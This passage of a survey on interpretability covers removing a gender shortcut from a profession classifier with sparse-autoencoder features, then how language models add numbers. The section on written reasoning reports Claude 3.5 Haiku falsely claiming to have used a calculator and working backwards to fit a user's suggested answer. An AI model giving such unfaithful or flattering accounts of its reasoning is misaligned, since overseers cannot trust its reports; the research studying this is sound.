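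The classifier used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers averaged the activations in its second-to-last layer over all the words of each biography and trained a linear classifier on these averages, without changing the language model itself.

On the test set, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, and its answer matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time (counting "nurse" as "woman"). Let a be its accuracy on people who fit the training pattern and b its accuracy on people who don't. Since the groups are equally large,

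- profession accuracy = (a + b) / 2
- gender accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

Solving these gives a = 99.3% and b = 24.5%. The classifier was almost always right about male professors and female nurses, but it misclassified about three quarters of female professors and male nurses. A classifier that used only gender would have misclassified all of them, so this one had also learned something about professions.

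### Splitting activations into SAE features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what it represents. A sparse autoencoder instead rewrites an activation x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is an SAE feature, a direction of length 1, and fᵢ(x) measures how active it is. The term b is the same for every input. The error term ε(x) is what the sum does not reproduce.

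Training minimises the size of the error plus a penalty on the total activity, λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|. The penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, so only a small share of the SAE features are active at once. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many SAE features as the activation has entries, or 32,768 at each place in the model. They trained the autoencoders on about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, so this step did not depend on the professions.

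### Finding the influential ones

The next step measures each SAE feature's indirect effect, which is how much the classifier's error would change if someone ablated that SAE feature and let the rest of the model respond:

indirect effect = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

Here a is the SAE feature's activity, do(a = 0) means setting it to zero, and m is the negative log of the probability that the classifier gives to the training label. A large positive effect means the SAE feature was helping the classifier produce that label.

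The experiment used 16 sparse autoencoders, which together have more than half a million SAE features. Ablating each one separately would take half a million runs for every biography. A much cheaper approximation uses the gradient, which a single backward pass gives for all of them:

indirect effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (0 − a)

The gradient's estimate of how much the error would rise without a feature can be badly wrong when the classifier is already confident. Suppose the log-odds of "nurse" are 3 × (female pronouns) + 1 × (nursing terms), and both features are 1 in a nurse's biography. The log-odds are then 4. Without the pronouns they would be 1, and the error would rise by about 0.30. But the error is nearly flat at log-odds of 4, so the gradient gives an estimate of only 0.05. The researchers therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between zero and the feature's actual activity. In this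 example, the average gives an estimate of 0.33, much closer to the actual rise.

They summed each SAE feature's effects over the words of a biography, then averaged these sums over biographies. The circuit consisted of the 67 features whose average was above a threshold.

### Judging, ablating and retraining

To interpret each of the 67 SAE features, the researchers read the passages of general text that activated it most and looked at which words became more or less likely when they ablated it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. Many detected gendered pronouns or names. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.

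Ablating these changes the activation to

x′ = x − Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ

where the sum covers only the irrelevant SAE features. The others stay as they were, and so does the error term.

An optional last step retrains the linear classifier on the same biographies. Gender still predicts every label in them, so retraining could restore the shortcut if the altered activations still strongly encoded gender.

The table gives the results on the balanced test set, in per cent.

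| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, except for a small gap in the worst group. By the same calculation as before, accuracy on male nurses and female professors rose from 24.5% to 84.5% after ablation and to 91.1% after retraining. Accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99.3% to 92.5% after ablation, then rose to 95.1% after retraining.

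Retraining also brought the gender score closer to 50%, the score expected of a classifier that ignores gender. This is good evidence that the ablation had removed most of the easily usable information about gender, because any that remained would have helped the classifier fit the retraining data.

### Why neurons did not work

Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons instead of SAE features, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. One neuron, for instance, responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences and to anything with capital letters or numbers, which does not show whether it helps detect gender or profession.

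They then gave the neurons an unfair advantage. Using the gender labels of the balanced set, which SHIFT never sees, they ablated the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Profession accuracy reached only 75.5%, so the trouble wasn't just that people couldn't read the neurons. Gender and profession seem to share many of them. Choosing 55 SAE features in the same way gave 88.5%, exactly what the human judgements had achieved. (The worst-group accuracy reported for that choice, 62.9%, is lower than SHIFT's, but it doesn't fit the other two scores, which imply that no group was below about 68%.)

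Human raters also found the most influential SAE features for this task easier to interpret than the most influential neurons, with average scores of 81.5 and 36.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters were machine-learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, so other people might find both harder to interpret.

The concept bottleneck in the table is a simpler alternative. It describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 words that the researchers chose, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation", and trains a classifier on those similarities. People specify the genuine features in advance, so they don't need to find the spurious one. The method did clearly worse than SHIFT on Pythia-70M, but not on larger models in later tests.

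### What the error term may hide

SHIFT leaves the autoencoders' error term in place, so any information about gender in that term still reaches the classifier. The error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

Even a small error can carry a lot of information. Suppose a nurse's biography produces the activation (4, 2, 0.5). An SAE feature for female pronouns accounts for the 4, a feature for nursing terms accounts for the 2, and the 0.5 is error. Ablating the pronoun feature leaves (0, 2, 0.5). The error is only about 1% of the original squared length, but if the third entry is always 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men, a classifier can still predict gender from it perfectly. The classifier would probably give such a weak signal little weight, as in the earlier example of a faint hospital signature, but a person who inspected only SAE features would not know the signal was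 there.

There is evidence that language models use information in the error term. Marks and colleagues also studied how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs. When they removed the error terms from the model's main stream of activations, its performance on that task collapsed.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested what happens to SHIFT when an autoencoder lacks many SAE features. They kept only 4,096 of the 32,768 at each place in the model. They also trained specialised autoencoders, by continuing the training of general ones on text that resembled five of the biographies. These are the scores without retraining the classifier:

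| Autoencoders | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Specialised | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 |
| General, one eighth of SAE features | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 |
| Specialised, one eighth of SAE features | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 |

With most of the general SAE features missing, the classifier still relied considerably on gender. This time, retraining did not help it abandon the shortcut and left the gender score at 68.8%. One would expect this if much of the gender information had moved into the error term. In practice, a person could judge every SAE feature in the circuit correctly and still leave a shortcut in place. The balanced test set exposed the problem here, but developers who need SHIFT may not have such a set.

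The specialised autoencoders' advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. Muhamed and colleagues selected SAE features using labels from balanced data, but their scores for the general autoencoders are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement. The two rows may therefore reflect different ways of choosing what to ablate. The worst-group figure of 88.5% is also slightly too high, since the other two scores imply a maximum of 86.8%. After retraining, the general and specialised autoencoders were almost level, at 89.0% and 89.5%.

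### Larger models

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a test of autoencoders. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with the right labels − original accuracy)

For the original experiment, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 86%.

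A classifier the researchers trained on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, relied mainly on profession, even though gender was just as predictive. It scored 86% on profession and 64% on gender. They then reversed the task, treating profession as the unwanted signal, so that there would be a substantial effect to remove. Ablation raised the gender score to 83% and lowered the profession score to 65%.

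A larger model, however, doesn't guarantee a sounder classifier. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the same model and the same two professions that scored 79.5% on gender but only 69.6% on profession. The two teams used different training procedures, and Karvonen and colleagues found that changing only the number of examples per training step could change how much a classifier relied on gender, which is another case of underspecification.

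Yin and colleagues also introduced CircuitLasso, a cheaper way to choose which SAE features to inspect. Instead of estimating indirect effects, it predicts the label directly from the SAE features zᵢ at one layer, by minimising

prediction error + λ Σᵢ |Aᵢ|

The penalty sets most of the weights Aᵢ close to zero, and a person inspects the SAE features with the largest weights. The table compares worst-group accuracy (%) on three models.

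| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 75.8 | 50.5 | 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 88.7 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 67.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.4 | 91.7 | 90.5 |

SHIFT with retraining worked well on all three models. Retraining was optional for Pythia-70M but essential for the two Gemma models, where ablation alone left a large gap. Gender doesn't seem to explain the gap, since ablation had already reduced the gender scores to 51.6% and 52.8%. More likely, the old classifier's weights no longer suited the altered activations, and retraining refitted them.

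CircuitLasso achieved similar accuracy to SHIFT in much less time, taking 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B compared with 908 for SHIFT. These times exclude human interpretation, which may well take longer. CircuitLasso reduced that work only slightly, from 71 SAE features to 59.

CircuitLasso is fast because it uses correlations in place of interventions, but this means that an explanation meant to reveal shortcuts can itself contain spurious correlations. In a separate analysis of the model GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked an SAE feature for words like "himself" to one for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and attribute it to biases in the data, such as the two ideas often occurring in the same sentences.

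The concept bottleneck's results weaken the case for SHIFT the most. On Gemma-2-9B, though not on the two smaller models, it matched or beat SHIFT with retraining, using 20 well-chosen words and no autoencoder. When people can easily list the genuine features, interpreting the model's internals may do little to improve accuracy. It would still show what the original classifier relied on, which the concept bottleneck is not designed to do.

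### An easy shortcut to recognise

Marks and colleagues write that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the spurious feature in advance. The method doesn't require that knowledge, but the researchers had built the training set themselves and knew that gender was the problem. Their experiment is therefore closer to the studies in which people already suspected a particular feature than to the one in which people rated a dog classifier without being warned of a problem.

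Karvonen and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model received five passages that activated an SAE feature and the words that the feature made more likely, and rated from 0 to 4 how closely these related to each of several concepts. Its agreement with human labels was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It often gave a 0 to SAE features that were related to a concept, which could lead to the removal of genuine features. The list of concepts included gender, so the model also had a hint.

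Gender is an unusually easy spurious feature to find in a biography because words like "she" and "his" indicate it directly. Karvonen and colleagues also applied SHIFT to Pythia-70M using only the autoencoder for the embedding, the model's first step, which gives each token a fixed vector regardless of context. Profession accuracy rose from 59% to 86%, compared with 88% when they used all 16 autoencoders. This suggests that most of the benefit came from suppressing individual words, so deleting the pronouns and names from the biographies might have worked nearly as well.

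The task therefore provides fairly little evidence about shortcuts that a large model computes from context. An overseer's approval, for example, is unlikely to correspond to a few words that a person could cross out. The procedure also runs on Gemma-2-9B, which is more than a hundred times the size of Pythia-70M, but the shortcut in that test was the same easy one. Better autoencoders may help with harder cases. A single autoencoder of a newer type called TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active SAE features, reached 90% on Pythia-70M, slightly more than the 16 older autoencoders together.

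### Coincidences among thousands of SAE features

Choosing from so many SAE features also risks picking some that match the label by chance. If none of 32,768 features were related to a label, a standard test at the 5% level would still flag about 1,600 of them. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied a method that limits the share of flagged features that are false discoveries.

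The method creates a "knockoff" of each SAE feature, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other SAE features but no connection of its own with the label. It then trains a classifier on the originals and the knockoffs together, and compares their weights:

Wⱼ = |weight of original j| − |weight of knockoff j|

For an irrelevant SAE feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, the method picks the smallest threshold t for which

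(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar ran a knockoff test on the 512 most active SAE features from one layer of Pythia-70M, using film reviews labelled positive or negative, and 129 passed. The test's guarantee is only approximate, because the knockoffs are built on the assumption that activity follows a bell curve, whereas SAE features are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as carrying no relevant signal. That claim is too strong, because features with a weak signal can also fail the test.

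In this paper, "spurious" mainly means coincidental. In the biographies, an SAE feature for female pronouns would easily pass the method's test, because its association with the label is real. The method could shorten the list of features to review, but a person would still have to judge them, and an intervention would still be needed to show that the classifier uses them.

### Shortcuts written as short programs

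*UNMASK*, which describes possible shortcuts as short programs, doesn't need an autoencoder. It tests a pattern by editing texts to remove it while keeping the correct answer the same. In a check of 100 edited texts, the edit had preserved the answer in 94.

One test used classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The classifier based on the language model BERT relied on nine of ten patterns that correlated with the labels, and the one based on RoBERTa relied on six. Neither relied on a pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although that pattern made the odds of its associated label about ten times as high.

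*UNMASK* also used the confirmed patterns to correct a BERT classifier that detects toxic online comments. It used them to sort the training examples into groups, then retrained the classifier's last layer on balanced groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as an earlier result that used hand-labelled groups (70.1%).

This approach would struggle with the professor and nurse biographies. Before editing any texts, *UNMASK* checks how often a classifier gives the answer associated with a pattern when the pattern is present but the correct label is different. For a pattern such as "refers to the subject as 'she'", this check requires biographies of female professors, and the training set has none. The balanced groups for retraining would be empty too. SHIFT was designed for training data that lacks such examples.

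*UNMASK* also can't find shortcuts that a short program can't express, such as a text's topic or style. SAE features can represent some of these. Karvonen and colleagues repeated their test on Amazon reviews, where the two signals were product type and whether the reviewer liked the product. They again found that ablating SAE features could reduce a classifier's reliance on the unwanted signal.

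## How language models add numbers, and whether the method is sound

Addition is a good test case for judging a model's method, because anyone can check the answers and mathematicians know several correct ways to reach them. Researchers can compare the mechanism inside a model with these known methods, whereas for the medical models, experts had to decide which features were genuine.

### Adding by rotation

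In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, much as hours on a clock start again after 12. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these first and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, so it had learned more than a list of answers.

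The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is 240° and 7 is 210°. Together they make 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock. This is correct, since 8 + 7 = 15, and 15 − 12 = 3. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two angles with these identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

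For 8 and 7, the identities give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, so the angle is 90°. The network then scores each possible answer c as cos(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With 113 numbers around one circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart, and an answer that is wrong by one would still score 0.998. The network avoids this problem by using five circles. On one of them, each step of 1 turns the angle by 14/113 of a full circle, and on the others by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113. It then adds up the scores. If all five circles had equal weight, the scores would be these:

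| Circle | Right answer | Answer 1 too high | Answer 8 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14/113 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35/113 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41/113 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42/113 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52/113 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The first circle can barely distinguish the right answer from one that is 8 too high, but the total clearly can.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account with ablations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased its error, while removing all the others reduced the error by 70%. Removing the directions in the network's activations that carry the five frequencies to the output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. This evidence is unusually strong because it shows both that the network depends on the trigonometric method and that it hardly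 uses anything else.

This is an unusual way to add, but it is correct for every pair of numbers because the trigonometric identities hold for every angle. Other kinds of network can learn it too. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in an image generator that learned modular addition with pictures in place of numbers.

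### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Unlike a network trained only to add, a general language model learns arithmetic along with everything else it learns from its training text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024.

The researchers first built a cross-layer transcoder as a more readable stand-in for the model. It is a relative of the sparse autoencoder and reproduces what the model's neurons compute. It has 30 million transcoder features, of which only a small number are active at once. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph whose points are active features and whose arrows show how strongly one feature contributes to another. They removed the weak contributions and grouped similar features by hand. To find out what each feature responded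 to in arithmetic, they plotted its activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

The graph for 36 + 59 had two main paths:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. Transcoder features for "something near 36" plus "something near 60" led to one for "the sum is near 92".
- The other path found the last digit. Transcoder features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 led to one for "the sum ends in 5".

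Together, the last digit and the rough estimate gave 95. If the model simply chose the number with the right last digit that was closest to its estimate, it would always be right when the estimate was off by less than 5. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, so when the method failed, it would typically be off by exactly 10. The real circuit has more parts, but this simplified version shows how a rough estimate can contribute to an exact answer.

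The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers had to test it on the original model. In companion experiments, they suppressed the transcoder features for the final 6, and the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was 8, as in 9 + 9. This fits the account of two separate paths. The exact number may be partly luck, though, because suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 ends in 2.

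Another test used a citation to the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of volume 36, the model in effect had to add 36 to 1959, and the same "6 + 9" transcoder feature was active. When the researchers replaced it with a "9 + 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The "6 + 9" feature was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and business costs, wherever the next number depended on such a sum. The model had therefore done more than memorise what usually follows "36+59=".

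When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same two paths as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process.

### A diagnosis that resembled a doctor's

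The same study traced how the model chose a question to ask about a patient. She was 32 years old and 30 weeks pregnant, with pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances.

In the graph, her condition and symptoms activated transcoder features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt never mentioned it. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. The pre-eclampsia features then activated others for further signs of the disease, including visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which could also explain the pain, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

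This resembles how a doctor would reason, forming a likely diagnosis from the findings and then asking about something that would help confirm it. The intervention supports the middle step, because without that step the model moved to the other diagnosis. But this was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that it doesn't justify trusting the model without a doctor.

In another, less reassuring example, the model suggested asking a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles whether he had chest pain. This is a good question because it helps distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. However, the features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from the man's symptoms, and the researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. They found that the model often seems to combine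 many rules of thumb, some more clinically sound than others.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models do arithmetic in much the same way, with a "bag of heuristics". They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

To find which components of the model mattered, researchers ran it on one problem, such as 226 − 68, and replaced one component's activation with its value from another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the answer changed a lot, the component was important. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons followed a recognisable rule. For example, one was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores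 of all answers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, or to results that leave a particular remainder when divided by a given number.

Several rules together can identify an answer that no single rule can. For 226 − 68, a rule for results between 150 and 180 and a rule for results ending in 8 leave only 158, 168 and 178. A rule for results between 140 and 165 would then leave only 158. In the model, each rule adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit it, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total.

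The researchers classified 91% of the important neurons by type of rule and then ablated one type at a time. Accuracy was about 95% before ablation. It fell by an average of 29 points on problems to which the ablated rule applied, and by less on other problems. One would expect this if each rule helps with certain problems and other rules partly make up for its absence. Ablating neurons from several of the rules that applied to a given problem lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number from rules that did not apply.

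They also tried to explain the model's mistakes. On average, the relevant neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer on problems the model got wrong than on problems it got right. A shortage of rules does not seem to be the cause, because the problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average. The difference in support helps explain the mistakes, but it comes from only 50 correct and 50 incorrect problems and would not reliably predict which sums the model would get wrong.

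The people who classified the neurons also chose the types of rule, which may have made the model's method look more like a collection of human rules than it is. These models also read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads it digit by digit might learn a method closer to the one taught in schools.

### Numbers on a helix

A rival account describes a single algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and argue that all three use a version of the trigonometric method. According to them, the models represent a number a approximately as

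helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

where C is a matrix that the researchers fit to the model's activations. The sine and cosine appear once for each of four periods T, which are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number therefore has a position on a straight line and on four circles, which together make a kind of helix. Adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
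|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Last two digits are 95 |

A model that used only the circle with period 100 could in principle get the right answer for sums below 100, but a little noise would cause errors. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart, compared with 36° on the circle with period 10.

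To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a problem with the first number changed. They then replaced the new number's activation with the original number's activation, or with a reconstruction of it, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. It rose by 8.34 with the full activation, 7.21 with the helix, 6.13 with a standard statistical summary that had as many dimensions as the helix, and 3.09 with a polynomial. A helix fitted to numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

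The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses to represent numbers in addition, but it is not a complete account of arithmetic. It did worse than the statistical summary on division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on a simple equation. The researchers found which layers turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They suspect that these layers use the trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. They also can't rule out that the models combine several methods. Even tiny networks trained on modular addition don't all learn the same method. Some learn the one that Nanda and colleagues found, called "Clock", and others learn one called "Pizza".

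The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because Nikankin and colleagues mostly describe what individual neurons do, while Kantamneni and Tegmark mostly describe how the model represents numbers. For example, a neuron that is active for sums ending in 5 follows a narrow rule, but its activity could also depend on the angle on the circle with period 10. The accounts do disagree about how many of these rules the helix explains. Kantamneni and Tegmark's account implies that it explains nearly all of them for addition, whereas Nikankin and colleagues argued that the similar circles found in earlier work explain only some.

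*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, for example, the model uses circles with periods suited to decimal numbers, such as 10 and 100, rather than a 12-month circle. It presumably works out 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. This seems more like a general method than a set of unrelated tricks. But the circuit consists of several parallel calculations, and the result of each is ambiguous until the model combines it with the others.

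*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct track the last digit and the tens digit of a sum, much as transcoder features do in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so these parts of the circuit are probably not artefacts of the transcoder.

Most of these language models are small, and all of them are old by the standards of late 2026. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, GPT-J got 80.5% of two-digit sums right and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. These figures are useful for studying the mechanisms, but they don't show how well current models add, and current models may use different methods.

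### Three standards for a sound method

To call a method of addition sound, one could require it to be correct over the whole range of inputs, to fail only in predictable ways, or to resemble the method people use.

Resemblance to how people add seems the least important, since the network that adds modulo 113 is correct without it. However, people can check a familiar method more easily. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to understand a network with a single layer.

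Correctness over the whole range matters most, but the range has to be specified. A memorised table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would give every answer in that range but couldn't give the answer to 100 + 1. Researchers can check every sum in such a small range without looking inside the model. Understanding the mechanism becomes more valuable when they can't test every input, as with long numbers or sums embedded in ordinary text. If they know a model has a general method, they have some reason to expect it to work on cases they haven't tried.

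A method that sometimes fails can still be sound enough to use if people know when it fails. A slide rule gives only about three significant figures, but engineers relied on it for generations because they knew this. The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths similarly predicts that the model's wrong answers will tend to be off by multiples of 10. Someone could test this by collecting those answers.

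By these standards, a bag of narrow rules can be sound. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5, so a rule that uses those last digits relies on genuine features of the problem, unlike one that uses a hospital's tag on an X-ray. The weakness of the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied was that their rules together sometimes gave too little support to the right answer.

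### Why written reasoning can't settle the question

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and it would be convenient if people could judge the method by reading it. The explanation about carrying the 1 is a warning against this, although the model wrote it only after answering. Lindsey and colleagues also examined three cases in which the model wrote its reasoning first:

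- To find the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the square root of 64, as it said it had.
- To find the cosine of 23,423, it said that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation.
- When a user suggested that the answer to a problem involving the same cosine was 4, the model worked backwards. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it reported a cosine of 0.8, which would make the final answer 4.

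All three explanations could look plausible to a reader. In the last case, suppressing the transcoder features for the suggested 4 made the model less likely to report 0.8. When the user suggested a different number, the reasoning also changed to end at that number. But in the square root problem, the model always reached the right answer, whatever the user suggested.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested more systematically whether written steps affect the answer. They replaced parts of the steps with random content and measured the change in accuracy. In a separate test, they left the steps alone but added a sentence to the question that suggested a wrong answer. These are some of their results:

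| | Unchanged | Steps randomised | Wrong answer suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, addition | 99.8% | 99.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4, multiplication | 81.6% | 4.0% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, addition | 99.6% | 27.8% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, multiplication | 99.0% | 65.2% | 98.2% |

GPT-4 hardly needed the written steps for addition, so reading them would reveal little about how it reached the answer. It depended on them almost completely for multiplication. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, depended on them for both tasks.

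Fu and colleagues think the answer should ideally depend on the written steps and not on suggestions in the question. This makes the steps more informative but doesn't guarantee a sound method, because a model that follows its own steps will also follow bad ones. DeepSeek-R1 got most sums wrong when its steps contained random content. Even when the steps determine the answer, they don't show how the model carries out each one. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15" could get the 15 from a memorised table, a set of rules or a helix.

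### Adding an irrelevant number

A behavioural test can find some unsound methods without relying on the model's explanations. One such test adds an irrelevant number to a problem. Suppose Ann has 36 apples and buys 59 more, 5 of which are small. She has 95 apples, but a model might subtract the 5 and answer 90. Using every number usually works in school exercises, since nearly all the numbers in them are needed. But it is a shortcut, because a number can appear in a question without belonging in the calculation.

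Fu and colleagues' test, which gives the model a wrong suggested answer, works in a similar way. The suggestion doesn't change what two numbers add up to, but suggested answers in ordinary text are often right, so a model could learn to give them some weight. GPT-4's accuracy on addition fell by 17 percentage points, even though its original written steps were still there, while DeepSeek-R1's fell by less than 2. Both models are old, and the results mainly show that a model can be almost perfect at ordinary sums and still be influenced by an irrelevant number.

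Each of these tests covers only the kind of irrelevant number that someone thought to include. A model that subtracts the 5 small apples might also have a bad method of addition, or it might have a good one and have only misread the question. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by looking for the addition circuit and checking which numbers reach it.

### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

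Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that model evaluation should include checks of this kind, since models with equal test scores can use very different methods. They think interpretation could help developers repair known faults, find bad reasoning behind good answers and anticipate failures, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None of the four common kinds of method they rate meets all three standards. They consider sparse autoencoders not reproducible, partly because the features these find depend on the training data.

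The work on addition does fairly well on the first two standards. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix could have failed when they inserted it into the model, but it mostly worked. Different teams have also found similar parts, such as the one for the last digit, using different tools on different models. Prediction is harder. Researchers correctly predicted the effect of the swap that changed 1995 to 1998, but it would be more useful to know in advance which ordinary problems a model will get wrong.

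The network that adds modulo 113 comes closest to showing what interpretation could add to testing. Its accuracy on new pairs stayed low for thousands of passes through the training data, so an ordinary test would have suggested that it was only memorising. Nanda and colleagues measured how well it did using only the five key frequencies, and found that the trigonometric method was developing well before the test scores improved. But they knew which frequencies to measure only because they had already studied the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when the improvement would come.

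## Models of physical data: diffraction patterns and planetary orbits

Physicists can calculate where the useful signal in an X-ray diffraction pattern should be, and they have known the law behind planetary orbits for more than three centuries. So, as with addition, they can compare what a model relies on with a method known to be correct.

### Two networks that analysed a titanium alloy

On October 19, 2026, researchers at Case Western Reserve University published a study of two neural networks that estimated how much of the titanium alloy Ti–6Al–4V was in each of two crystal forms, alpha and beta. Both networks were accurate, but one relied on noise, according to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (2026).

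When X-rays pass through a crystal, the waves scattered by its evenly spaced layers of atoms cancel out in most directions but reinforce each other at certain angles. The bright spots, rings or spikes that a detector records at those angles are diffraction peaks, also called Bragg reflections. The angles follow from Bragg's law,

nλ = 2d sin θ

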